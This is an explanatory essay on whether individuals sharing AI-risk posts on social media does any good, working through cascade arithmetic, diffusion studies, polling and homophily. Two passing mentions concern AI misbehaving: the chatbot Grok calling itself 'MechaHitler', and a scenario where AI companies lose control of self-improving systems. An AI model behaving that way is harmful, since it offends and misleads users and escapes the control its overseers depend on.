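# Sharing AI risk content on social media as an individual contribution

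## What sharing AI risk content means, and the argument for doing it

AI risk content consists of articles, videos, posts and memes warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Campaign groups that want governments to slow or halt advanced AI development ask their supporters to share it on social media. Sharing takes about a minute and requires no money, technical skill or access to politicians. Whether it achieves anything depends on who sees the post and what they do next.

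Suppose a nurse with 300 contacts on a social network posts a five-minute video one evening in which a researcher explains how people might lose control of AI systems smarter than they are. The post may have no effect, because few of her contacts open the app that night and those who do scroll past. A cousin who had never thought about the subject may watch to the end and come away worried. A colleague who has worried for a year without telling anyone may skip the video but notice that the nurse posted it, and bring the subject up at lunch. Someone may repost it to 300 contacts of their own. The post could also backfire. An old friend who is sick of the topic may mute her, or the nurse may feel that she has done her part and never write the letter she had been meaning to send to her representative.

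### What counts as a share, and who can see it

The nurse could have done any of four things. She could have made content herself, by filming the video or drawing a meme. She could have reposted someone else's video publicly, putting it in front of her contacts with her name attached. She could have written a public post of a line or two about why the subject frightens her. Or she could have forwarded the video privately, by direct message or group chat, to people she picked. Third parties can see all of these except the private forward.

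Here, *sharing* means reposting, writing a short post or forwarding something privately, and a share is public unless described as private. Making videos is a different line of work. It has professionals and now some funding, including an eight-week fellowship for experienced creators that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on.

Platforms count *views*, or impressions. A view is one display of the post on a screen, so a contact who scrolls past the video twice without watching any of it adds two views. *Reach* is the number of different people the platform showed the post to. The nurse has 300 contacts, but her reach also depends on the platform's *ranking system*, the software that selects which posts each user sees and in what order. It might show her video to forty of those contacts, or to strangers. Any contact who reshares the video can set off a *cascade*, the chain of reshares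 that starts from one post.

*Homophily* is the tendency of people to have ties to others like themselves. Nurses tend to know other nurses, and people who worry about AI probably know others who do. A *perceived norm* is what a person believes others think or do (a descriptive norm) or approve of (an injunctive norm). This belief can shape behaviour even when it is wrong. For example, someone who thinks none of her friends care about AI risk may not mention it at dinner with them, even if half of them are privately worried.

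### Two arguments for sharing

There are two reasons to expect the nurse's post to do some good, and they are easy to confuse. The first is the *information route*, in which sharing helps because people learn something from the content. It requires *outsiders*, people in the possible audience who are not already concerned about AI risk.

1. Some people see the share.
2. Some of the people who see it are outsiders.
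3. Some of those outsiders take it in: they watch or read it and follow the point.
4. Taking it in changes their view.
5. The change of view leads somewhere, such as a vote, a letter, a donation or a conversation.

On the *norm route*, sharing helps because people see that someone they know cares.

1. Contacts notice who shared the content.
2. They revise their estimate of how many people care about AI risk.
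3. The revision makes them readier to speak or act.

The information route is a chain of fractions, and the fractions multiply. Let $s$ be the fraction of the 300 contacts who see the post, $o$ the fraction of those who are outsiders, $a$ the fraction of those outsiders who take it in, $b$ the fraction of those who change their view, and $d$ the fraction of those who then do something about it. Leaving cascades aside, the expected number of people whom one post moves to act is

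$$300 \times s \times o \times a \times b \times d.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a third of the nurse's 300 contacts see the post (100 people), a quarter of those are outsiders (25), a fifth of the outsiders watch the video (5), and one of the five changes her mind. If one in ten people who change their minds goes on to act, the nurse needs about ten posts to get one new person to act. That assumes each post reaches fresh outsiders, which repeated posts to the same contacts would not. This isn't obviously a bad return for ten minutes' work, though it depends heavily on what the act is. If the audience includes no outsiders, the expected number of new people who act is zero, however good the video is.

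The norm route can work even if nobody watches the video. The colleague who brought up AI at lunch learned from the post only that the nurse was worried about it. A contact who is already concerned about AI adds no value on the information route, but she can be the most valuable person in the audience on the norm route, provided she had underestimated how many people around her shared the worry.

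So the routes call for different audiences. The information route depends on reaching outsiders, who are scarce among a worried person's friends because of homophily. The norm route depends on reaching people who identify with the sharer, because they learn little from a stranger's post about what is normal among people like themselves. Homophily means the sharer's friends are likely to fit that description, but in a circle where everyone already talks about AI risk, one more post gives nobody a reason to revise their beliefs.

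The choice between a public share and a private forward depends on the same difference. With a private forward, the nurse can pick an outsider and add a reason to press play, which helps with the second and third premises of the information route. But only the recipient learns that she cares, so the norm route mostly doesn't apply.

Both lists of premises leave out the downsides of sharing. Repeated messages on one subject can cause *message fatigue*, a weariness that leads to avoidance, irritation or inattention. Sharing is also a form of *token support*, an easy and visible act for a cause, and it may replace something more demanding. A full account has to subtract these downsides from any benefit the two routes produce.

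### Who recommends it, and in what words

*Take action*, PauseAI's web page for new supporters of its campaign to pause the development of the most powerful AI, gives the plainest instruction: "Share about AI risk on social media." The next item invites supporters to create articles, videos or memes. The aim is to inform more people, as the page opens by stating that the group of people aware of AI risks "is still small". Sharing is one item in a long list, though, and does not rank especially high. PauseAI calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered" and describes winning over one person in government as the most important thing a supporter can do. It also advises supporters to be bold and leave out hedges and caveats unless someone asks for them.

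A preview of PauseAI's redesigned *Get Involved* page sorts actions by how long they take. It lists sharing under "I have an hour", alongside writing to elected representatives and talking to a friend or neighbour. PauseAI asks people to tag it when they share.

PauseAI's *Growth strategy* also stresses visibility: "We cannot grow if we are not seen." It tells members to prefer public channels over direct messages, but this advice is about openness inside the movement, so that newcomers can join in and outsiders can trust it. It hardly counts as a finding about persuasion. The document also acknowledges that movements mostly grow through face-to-face, personal contact, which is a reason not to expect much from posts.

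ControlAI, another campaign group, gives the clearest statement of the norm route. *Ways to take action* says that a public commitment to AI safety advocacy can "inspire others to learn more" and "signal the breadth of concern about AI safety". The second phrase describes the norm route almost exactly. Reposting a video is a smaller act than making a public commitment, and how much it signals the same concern is an open question.

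*Mode 6*, a volunteer guide for people who want to act alone, without events or coordination, by contrast rates a direct message with a brief personal note as "high-signal", along with a comment on a relevant post that adds a link and a sentence of framing. It rates mass-posting without context and arguing in comment threads as "low-signal". The guide says that "quality of share matters more than quantity" but offers no data for these ratings. They make sense if the aim is to get one particular outsider to open a link, but a direct message is close to useless for showing a wide circle that an ordinary person cares.

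Wilson makes the fullest case for the information route in *Effective AI Outreach*. He wants a mass movement large enough to force governments to intervene, and he cites nuclear disarmament and climate campaigns as precedents. From conversations with friends and family, he concluded that sceptics mostly haven't understood what the risks of AI are, rather than having rejected the arguments about them. If he is right, they mainly lack information.

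He then ran a pilot study with 100 Americans, 20 friends and family members and 80 people recruited through the paid survey platform Prolific. Each read one of four short texts: a summary of expert concern, an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals literally, an analogy in which a child must hire an adult to run a company, or a story of gradual loss of control. The whole exercise took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said the reading had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% of the sample who said "much more". The story scored highest, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

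This is weak evidence for sharing. Wilson had no control group, and he measured change by asking people directly whether the text had changed their concern, which encourages them to say yes. The larger problem is that his participants had agreed to read, most of them for money, whereas nobody pays the nurse's contacts to stop scrolling. His design therefore takes the nurse's first and third premises as given and tests only the fourth.

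### Who doubts it

People within AI safety also have doubts, many of them about whether the effort would do more good elsewhere. *Why aren't we promoting social media awareness of x-risks*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the optimistic case that social media is probably the fastest and cheapest way to convince people that existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, are a real problem. One commenter agrees that media projects deserve more money than they get, but rates public protests as better value at the margin because fewer people work on them, they attract press coverage, and their drama may lead people to take the problem more seriously. The commenter also rates some policy work above media projects because it can succeed by changing far fewer minds, though the people it must persuade spend their days hearing competing pleas.

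That comparison is about budgets for professional videos, so it applies poorly to the nurse, who spent a minute of her time rather than grant money and was not choosing between a repost and a protest. It would apply to her only if posting made her less likely to attend the protest. The same reply lists objections that its writer has heard and rejects, including that AI developers ignore public opinion and that public messages will inevitably get distorted and leave everyone worse off.

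*Why social media algorithms are actively hurting EA*, by a former product-growth worker at technology companies, argues that social media distorts careful ideas. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long included AI risk among its causes.) The piece claims that such ideas go viral only as provocative soundbites, because ranking systems favour the most extreme version. Its example is the recent debate about when very powerful AI will arrive, in which the versions that trended were often unrecognisable to the researchers behind them. It also argues that the resulting attention is indiscriminate and brings in people looking for an argument.

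The essay relies on observation, without counts of posts or audiences, and it criticises virality, which a post to 300 people will seldom reach. But the objection applies to the nurse in another way, because she can only repost what she has seen, and if ranking systems favour the lurid version, she is likely to have seen that one.

### How many outsiders remain

PauseAI's premise that few people are aware of the danger looks dated, at least for the United States. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released by the Quinnipiac University Poll on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

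Far fewer people agree with a stronger claim. Three weeks later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported on a poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. The two results are compatible, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty may be very concerned and still not call the risk high.

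If the nurse's contacts mirrored American adults, about 75 of the 300 would be outsiders by the Quinnipiac question, and about 200 if an outsider is anyone who doesn't see a high risk of extinction. The smaller figure is probably the better count of people with no worry to build on, though it may be too low, because it's easy to tell a pollster you're "somewhat concerned" without being very worried.

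People who have that sort of concern can also give AI little thought in daily life. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 22% of American adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI from day to day. Worry has risen since, but more people worry about prices. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), half of Americans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, against 73% for the price of food and consumer goods and 74% for gas and energy. The comparison is loose because Pew asked about the economy, not catastrophe. Still, many of the nurse's contacts have already heard that AI might be dangerous, so a shared post would have to make the subject a higher priority for them.

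The remaining outsiders are unevenly spread across the political divide. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. In the ABC News poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. A liberal nurse with mostly liberal friends can therefore reach fewer outsiders than the national figures imply, and a conservative nurse with mostly conservative friends can reach more.

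## How far a single share travels

The estimate that the nurse needs about ten posts to get one new person to act left out cascades, which are what people hope for when they want a post to "go viral". In a cascade, the cousin reposts the video, two of the cousin's friends repost it in turn, and within a week thousands of strangers have seen it. How likely that is depends mostly on one number.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

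Let $m$ be the average number of new viewers that each viewer brings in. It equals the chance that a viewer reshares the post, multiplied by the number of new people who see each reshare. If $v$ people see the nurse's own post, they bring in $vm$ more, those bring in $vm^2$, and so on. When $m$ is below 1, every round is smaller than the one before, and the total is

$$v + vm + vm^2 + \dots = \frac{v}{1-m}.$$

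In another invented example, set on an evening with less activity than the earlier one, 30 contacts see the post, one viewer in 100 reshares it, and each reshare reaches 30 new people. Then $m = 0.01 \times 30 = 0.3$, and the total is $30/0.7$, or about 43 people. The first round of reshares adds nine people, the second fewer than three, and all later rounds together about one.

Few posts would have an audience near that average. The chance that none of the 30 contacts reshares is $0.99^{30}$, about 74%, so roughly three times out of four the nurse reaches only her 30 contacts. The remaining posts average about 79 viewers.

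The total rises steeply as $m$ gets close to 1. With the same 30 first viewers, an $m$ of 0.6 gives 75 people, 0.9 gives 300 and 0.99 gives 3,000. At 1 or above the formula no longer applies, because the rounds stop shrinking and the post keeps spreading until it runs out of new people. Epidemiologists call this quantity the reproduction number of a disease, and a value above 1 is roughly what people mean when they say a post spread like a virus.

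In real networks, friends have friends in common, so many of the people who see the cousin's repost will already have seen the nurse's, which lowers $m$. Resharers also have audiences of very different sizes. If one of the nurse's contacts is a newsreader with 50,000 followers, that person's repost would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

### How large cascades get

*The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012) reconstructed cascades on seven online services. The cascades included links to news stories and YouTube videos on Twitter (now X), a charity campaign, an online game and a paid phone service. Each cascade began with someone who posted a link or signed up without visible prompting from a contact, and included everyone who then followed suit.

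Depending on the service, between 73% and 96% of cascades consisted of the first person alone. More than 96% ended within one step of that person, and fewer than 1% had more than seven members. The average size ranged from 1.1 to 1.4 people. Goel and colleagues found no sign that a few very large cascades accounted for most of the activity. Only 1% to 6% of all the people who posted or signed up were more than one step away from the person who started the cascade.

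Large cascades are so rare that finding them takes a bigger sample. For *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) collected a year of tweets, starting in July 2011, that linked to popular sites for news, videos, images and petitions. The sample included 622 million pieces of content and about 1.2 billion posts. The average cascade had 1.3 posts, so every ten people who introduced a link set off, on average, three further posts between them. About one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and one in 100,000 reached 1,000. The rate for what they called "viral hits" was closer to one in a million.

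If each post leads to $m$ further posts, the average cascade has $1/(1-m)$ posts, so an average of 1.3 gives a rough value of 0.23 for $m$. The same value applies to viewers if a reshare reaches about as many people as the original did, in which case the nurse's 30 viewers would become 39. Her own $m$ is probably lower, because the average includes celebrities and news organisations whose posts get thousands of reshares. However, the counts leave out private forwards, which would raise the estimate. In their 2012 paper, Goel and colleagues guessed that such hidden sharing was a small part of the total, which may have been truer then than it is now.

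The average of 1.3 already includes the most successful posts, so the chance of a big success is not a reason to expect more per post. Such successes were too rare and too small to raise the average further.

To see how the rare large cascades grew, Goel and colleagues measured the average number of steps between any two posters in the same cascade. This average is near 2 when everyone reshares directly from one account, and much higher when a post passes along long chains of friends. For images and videos with 10,000 posts or more, the median of this average was below 3. Cascade size was almost unrelated to the average number of steps for images, videos and petitions, and only weakly related for news. Popularity depended mainly on the size of the largest single broadcast. The four largest cascades in the 2012 data fit this pattern. In two of them, nearly everyone got the link from one user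 with a very large following.

Petitions spread further from person to person. Their median was between 7 and 8, equivalent to three or four generations of resharing, and Goel and colleagues suspect this is because few big accounts promote petitions. A petition to pause AI development might spread the same way, with ordinary sharers accounting for more of its reach. Still, petitions were by far the least common of the four kinds of content, and the comparison covers only those that had already reached 100 posts.

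### What newer work adds

The Twitter studies counted posts because the researchers couldn't tell who had seen them. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, and could also count views. They covered every post by American adults that got at least one reshare between July 2020 and the start of February 2021, about 1.02 billion posts. The 1.2% of these posts that reached 100 reshares got 54.5% of all the views.

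More than half of the large cascades started from Pages, the accounts that celebrities, brands and politicians use. A Page can have unlimited followers, while an ordinary user can have at most 5,000 friends. Lazer calls the typical pattern "a big bang". Northeastern University reported his example of a post on Taylor Swift's Page, which has an audience of 80 million.

The 1.2% is not comparable with Twitter's one in 4,000, because the Facebook count leaves out posts that nobody reshared. The figures for views are more informative. About one reshared post in 80 got over half of the views, which makes large cascades look more important than they did on Twitter. But 45.5% of views went to posts with fewer than 100 reshares, so small cascades supply a large part of what people see, even though each one is tiny.

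On Facebook, posts that fact-checkers had rated false spread mainly through long chains of user-to-user reshares, and together they reached millions of people. Users rather than Pages started 89% of the roughly 114,000 large cascades of these posts. González-Bailón and colleagues think this is probably because Facebook aimed its penalties at Pages and Groups and mostly spared individuals. So content can reach a large audience from person to person without help from big accounts. But fewer than 1% of users produced most of the false posts, and they are very different from a nurse who shares one video in an evening.

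In all these studies, it is also hard to tell who got a post from whom. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, point out that X and Bluesky credit every reshare to the original poster, which hides everyone in between. If the nurse's colleague finds a post through her repost and reposts it, the platform's data link the colleague to the original author and leave the nurse out. DeVerna and colleagues reassigned the credit by assuming that people are more likely to have got a post from recent resharers and from those with many followers. On average, 91% of the Twitter users in their data and 56% of the Bluesky users gained a little influence, while most of the biggest accounts lost a lot. This is mildly encouraging for people with small accounts, but there is no true record to check the reassignment against.

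The 2012 and 2016 Twitter studies avoided the crudest form of this error by tracing reshares through the list of accounts each user followed. That method suited Twitter in 2011 better than it would suit X now. DeVerna and colleagues cite estimates that half or more of X's "For You" feed comes from accounts the user does not follow, and that friends' posts take up only 17% of the time people spend on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. In such feeds the formula can be wrong in both directions, because strangers may see the nurse's post without anyone resharing it, and her friends may never see it.

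Reposting the same item several times doesn't seem to help a small account spread it further. *Attentional DoS* (2026) compares cascades on X in which an account reposted an item repeatedly with similar cascades that had no repeats. Where the main repeater had a small audience, the cascade after seven days was a little over 40% of the size of its match. This doesn't prove that repetition does harm, because repeaters may be drawn to posts that are already failing.

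### Sharing without clicking

A reshare adds to a cascade whether or not the sharer has looked at the content. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2025) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. People forwarded the links without clicking on them about 75% of the time. Politically extreme content and content that matched the user's politics got more of these shares, and partisans made more of them than neutral users did.

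The 75% figure covers only people who forward links, so it doesn't show how many people read what their friends post. It leaves out the cousin who watches the nurse's whole video and never passes it on, and the contact who scrolls past. The remaining 25% may also include people who opened an article and closed it without reading it.

The figure may also overstate how careless the sharers were. Eugene Cho Snyder, the study's second author, told her university, NJIT, that some people may have studied the content in other ways before sharing it. Someone who watched a video on YouTube and later shared a link to it on Facebook would presumably count as not having clicked. The researchers also used links that people had shared more than 2,395 times, because the random noise that Facebook adds to protect privacy distorts large counts less. The figure may therefore not apply to a video shared among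 a dozen friends.

If the rate held for the nurse's video, three out of four people who shared it would have seen only the title and thumbnail. That would weaken the information route after the first step. The nurse can tell her cousin what the researcher says and why it worried her, but a friend of a friend would get the link from someone who may not know what is in the video. The norm route would weaken less because it doesn't need anyone to watch the video.

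### The price of one share

For AI risk content itself, the most detailed figures concern a video that 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, released in 2025. It retells *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of what they build. The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time. (The team dated the count December 2024, evidently a slip, since the video did not exist then.)

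That is about nine and a half minutes per view. The video cost around $160,000 to make, including staff time, so 80,000 Hours spent about 11 cents for each hour people watched.

As far as YouTube could track, 4% of the first video's 8.9 million views, or about 356,000, came from outside the platform. Some of those presumably came from a newsletter that 80,000 Hours sent to 500,000 people. For the team's second video, about the episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, the share was 1.1%. The team took the difference as a sign that people had passed the first video around more in group chats and on social media.

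These figures can be used to estimate what the nurse's share is worth. In the earlier example, five outsiders watched her video. If they had each watched this video for the average time, she would have added about 47 minutes of viewing, worth about nine cents at 11 cents an hour. A cascade of the average size on Twitter would raise that to 11 cents. By this estimate, if posting took her one minute and she values her time at more than about $5 an hour, she would do better to give 80,000 Hours what that minute is worth to her.

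The nine-cent figure isn't a literal value for the nurse's share, because it uses the average cost of a hit, 11 cents an hour, and another $160,000 would not reliably buy another 8.9 million views. At the second video's 39 cents an hour, her 47 minutes would be worth about 31 cents. If the first video had got 50,000 views, the top of the team's forecast, each view would have cost $3.20 and her five viewers $16. Nine cents is roughly what a share is worth when the content would succeed anyway. Five viewers matter far more to a good video that hardly anyone has found, so a person who wants her share to count has some reason to choose that video over one that everybody is already watching.

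The price also leaves out some of a share's effects. If the nurse mentions the video and her cousin looks it up on YouTube, the view counts as coming from search, and a link opened from a messaging app may not show up as external traffic. The timing of a share could matter more. Many of the first viewers came from the newsletter, and the proportion of people who clicked on the video when YouTube offered it to them rose afterwards, as YouTube found audiences who liked it better. If early viewers help get a video recommended, a share in the first few hours could lead to many later views that nobody would trace back to it. The team has not published an estimate of how often that happens.

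Even a much larger share may have no visible effect. Hank Green, a science presenter with a huge following on YouTube, told his audience to watch the second video and then watch it again so that YouTube would show it to everyone. The team found no clear bump in the video's views afterwards, though they guessed he had brought in some subscribers. His post may well have done something, since a few thousand extra views would be hard to spot on the graph of a video with 2.7 million. The nurse's share would be far too small to see on the graph whether or not it had an effect, and the cost per hour doesn't measure whether those viewing minutes had any impact.

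### The thread that 171 million views made famous

An AI risk thread spread unusually widely in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon had joined X only that January. The Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* (2026) reported that he had asked only about ten people to share the thread. Ten minutes after he posted it, Kokotajlo reposted it to his 50,000 followers. The thread passed 90 million views within 24 hours and later reached 171 million.

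X counts views, not people, so its count doesn't show that 171 million *people* had read the message, as Kleine Zeitung wrote. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, written when the count was 164.8 million, uses the word "views". If the average person saw the thread three times (an invented figure), it reached 57 million people, and fewer than that read it to the end.

The cascade formula makes it hard to believe that ten shares grew into 171 million views. If every one of Kokotajlo's followers saw his repost and the rest of the spread grew from there, the total, counting each view as one viewer, is 3,420 times the starting audience. That requires an $m$ of 0.9997, and it would be a strange coincidence for $m$ to be that close to 1 without going over. More plausibly, $m$ was well above 1 for some hours and then fell, or new broadcasts kept restarting the spread among new audiences.

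There were plenty of new broadcasts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, added that people closest to the technology tend to grow more worried as they become more senior. Coxon gave interviews to Wired, Axios, CBS News and CNN. That weekend Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a collective slowdown in developing the most advanced models, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind supported him. All of this was partly a result of the thread's success, and it must also have sent more people to the thread. Only X could work out how many views came from each source.

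The thread also had advantages the nurse can't copy. Coxon had drafted it and revised it several times with a friend, hoping it would go "a bit viral". He had spent three years training models at the two companies he was accusing, and he left two months before his shares were due to vest. Some people still doubted his authority. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. A nurse who posts the same warning in her own words can expect much less attention.

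Each ordinary sharer probably added very little. A repost gained a viewer only if that person would otherwise have missed the thread, and with 90 million views in a day, a user's contacts on X had a good chance of seeing it anyway. Together, ordinary sharers may have mattered a great deal, since thousands of small reposts and replies in the first hours could have kept the thread in people's feeds until the press noticed. This is a guess, because nobody has published a breakdown of the reposts by account size.

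Ordinary people could also share the news with anyone who doesn't use X. A Tom's Guide writer got a text from their mother asking why a researcher would say such a thing. She had already heard the warning and wanted someone she knew to explain it, which a private message can do better than a repost.

A few months earlier, in February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, had similar success on the same platform with an essay warning that AI would soon take over most jobs done on a screen. The essay falls outside AI risk content as defined here because it was about unemployment rather than catastrophe. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported that it had 33 million views and 53,000 likes within days, or about one like for every 620 views.

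Many of the people who spread Shumer's essay hated it. One editor called it "AI-generated word salad", and others dismissed it as a thinly disguised ad for AI tools, though Matt Walsh, a conservative commentator, called it "a really good article". All of these posts publicized the essay, so an unknown number of its 33 million views came from people warning their followers not to believe it.

Both cases came to public attention because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how the next post will do. Goel and colleagues (2012) named this as one of the main weaknesses of earlier research, since successful spread is much easier to observe than failure. For instance, an early repost by someone well connected appears to explain Coxon's success, but Kokotajlo has presumably reposted many other warnings to the same 50,000 followers, and hardly anyone remembers those. *Prestige bias drives the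 viral spread of content reposted by influencers* (2024) makes a similar case for influential early resharers in general, but its analysis of how far such chains run covers only posts with more than 5,000 reposts.

Measuring the odds of a viral hit requires following every post from the moment it goes up, as the Twitter studies did with links. In those studies, about one cascade in a million became a viral hit, and that rate includes posts by people with millions of followers. Someone who shared a link every day for fifty years would post about 18,000 times and, at those odds, would have roughly a 2% chance of ever starting a hit.

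## Homophily: how many of the people a sharer can reach already agree

A share almost never goes viral, so most of the people who see it will be the sharer's own contacts. The information route works only if some of those contacts are outsiders. Homophily reduces the number of outsiders, and the worry is that it leaves so few that people who post about AI risk reach almost no one but each other.

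People end up with friends like themselves partly because of who is around to meet. An AI researcher works among other AI researchers, and she would befriend some of them even if she had no preference for their company. People also choose friends like themselves, as when someone with varied colleagues has lunch with the ones who share her worries. In *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks*, Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2009) used a model of how friendships form to estimate the two effects separately, and found that both were significant. Students preferred friends of their own race, and they also met students of their own race more often than the school's makeup would predict.

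That study concerned race among teenagers, so its estimates don't carry over to opinions about AI, but the distinction is useful to a sharer. A researcher whose circle agrees with her because of where she works can meet people outside her field by joining a choir, for example, but this won't help much if she befriends only the singers who already share her views.

An *echo chamber* is a more extreme case, in which people get information only from those who think as they do. A person's contacts can be strongly homophilous without being close to an echo chamber.

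### Coleman's index

Suppose 40% of a sharer's contacts are concerned about AI risk. Whether that shows much homophily depends on how common concern is in the population. In 1958 the sociologist James Coleman proposed an index that takes this into account. If $w$ is a group's share of the population and $H$ is its share of a member's contacts, the index is

$$\frac{H - w}{1 - w}.$$

The inbreeding homophily index is 0 when a member's contacts mirror the population and 1 when they all belong to the member's own group. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010) show why $H$, the share of friendships that are within the group, misleads on its own. They compare two groups, one with 95% of the population and the other with 5%, whose members all have 96% of their friendships within their own group. The index is 0.2 for the large group, whose members would have about 95% of their friendships within it if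 they chose friends at random, and about 0.96 for the small one.

As an invented example for AI risk, suppose 10% of the population is concerned in a demanding sense, such as having thought about the danger in the past week, and 40% of the sharer's 300 contacts are. The index is $(0.4 - 0.1)/0.9$, or 0.33. She still has 180 contacts who are not concerned in this sense, even though the rate of concern among her contacts is four times the rate in the population.

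The formula can be rearranged to show what the index does to an audience. With $n$ contacts and an index of $I$, the number of outsiders is

$$n(1 - w)(1 - I).$$

So the index is the fraction of outsiders that homophily removes. Without homophily she would have 270 outsiders, and an index of a third means she has 90 fewer.

Using the same figures, suppose that everyone in a population of 1,000 has 300 contacts and all ties are mutual. The 100 concerned people have 180 outsider contacts each, which makes 18,000 ties, or 20 for each of the 900 outsiders. The average outsider would already know 20 concerned people, any of whom could have told her about AI risk. A share therefore adds most for outsiders who know hardly anyone concerned, or whose concerned friends keep quiet. Who reshares also matters, because a concerned person's repost goes to an audience that is 60% outsiders, while an outsider's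 goes to one that is 93% outsiders.

Based on the opinion polls, the nurse has about 75 or about 200 outsiders, depending on the question. A homophily index of a third would reduce those numbers to 50 or about 133, so the definition of an outsider affects the estimate more than homophily does.

### How politically mixed people's contacts are

The index of 0.33 is invented too. Researchers have measured its equivalent for party politics in much more detail, mostly on Facebook.

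*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) studied 10.1 million American users who stated their ideology in their profiles. Among friends who also stated an ideology, 20% of the median liberal's were conservatives and 18% of the median conservative's were liberals. For a quarter of liberals, the share of conservatives was 9% or less, and for another quarter it was 36% or more.

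Bakshy and colleagues then looked at 226,000 news stories that users shared over six months from July 2014. If liberals had got their news from random users, about 45% of it would have been "cross-cutting", meaning shared mainly by the other side, but 24% of the news their friends shared was cross-cutting. For conservatives the figures were 40% and 35%. If we treat stories as contacts, these figures give an index of about 0.47 for liberals and 0.13 for conservatives. The invented 0.33 falls between them.

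People narrowed the range further by choosing what to click on. After adjusting for a story's position in the feed, conservatives were 17% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on a congenial one, and liberals were 6% less likely. All three researchers worked for Facebook, which stood to benefit from the finding that users' own choices limited what they saw more than its software did. The study also covers only people who stated their politics in their profile, and they may choose friends differently from those who don't.

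*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) avoided that restriction by using Facebook's own estimates of users' politics, which covered all 231 million Americans who used the site each month. In the summer of 2020, the median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, 14.7% from sources on the other side, and the rest from sources that leaned neither way. The typical feed tilted heavily towards the user's own side but was not an echo chamber, since only about one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

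Nyhan and colleagues also ran an experiment with 23,377 volunteers. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook showed half of them less content from like-minded sources, reducing its share of what they saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. Much of what replaced it came from sources that leaned neither way, and the other side's share rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. People in this group were slightly less likely than the control group to react to a given post from the other side, and more likely to react to a like-minded one. The researchers detected no effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including extremity and dislike of the other party.

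This suggests that homophily is not the only obstacle, since an outsider who sees a post may not care about it. But the volunteers were in the middle of a bitter election and had held views on the parties for years. Many outsiders have never formed a firm opinion on AI risk, so they may be easier to persuade.

### Friends are a better route to outsiders than Pages

Much of the segregation on Facebook comes from the accounts people follow, and less from their friends. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) examined political news among 208 million American users during the 2020 election and found high segregation, including a large body of news that only conservatives saw, with no equivalent among liberals. According to Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content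 on Facebook, researcher says*, news from Pages and groups was much more segregated than news from friends. Lazer attributes this to people keeping friends they disagree with but having no reason to follow a Page they dislike.

This is good news for the nurse. Most followers of a campaign group's Page sought it out, whereas her contacts include in-laws and old classmates who never asked to hear about AI. She can show the group's video to people the group can't easily reach itself.

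How segregated the news looks depends on what researchers count. Solomon Messing, one of the three researchers on the 2015 study, points out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the 2020 data show far more segregation when González-Bailón and colleagues compare single articles than when they compare whole websites. Liberals and conservatives may both read the New York Times but share different columnists' work. Messing also notes that liberals saw far more cross-cutting news in 2020 than in his own study, and conservatives less, so the 2014 gap between them was not a fixed feature of their friendships. So even if a sharer posts a warning about AI from a newspaper with a mixed readership, it may circulate almost entirely among people who already agree with it.

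### Which kind of likeness matters for AI risk

All of this evidence is about party politics, but views on AI risk follow party lines only loosely. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that recent endorsers of a declaration of AI policy priorities included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right, and Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left.

The polls allow a rough check on how much political sorting matters. In YouGov's 2026 figures, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned. If a liberal has 300 contacts, of whom 20% are conservative (the median share) and the rest are liberal, about 173 would be concerned and 127 would be outsiders. A conservative with 300 contacts, 18% of them liberal and the rest conservative, would have about 159 outsiders. Counting all the remaining contacts as political allies exaggerates the sorting, but the difference is still only 32 people, so a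 strong political divide has a modest effect.

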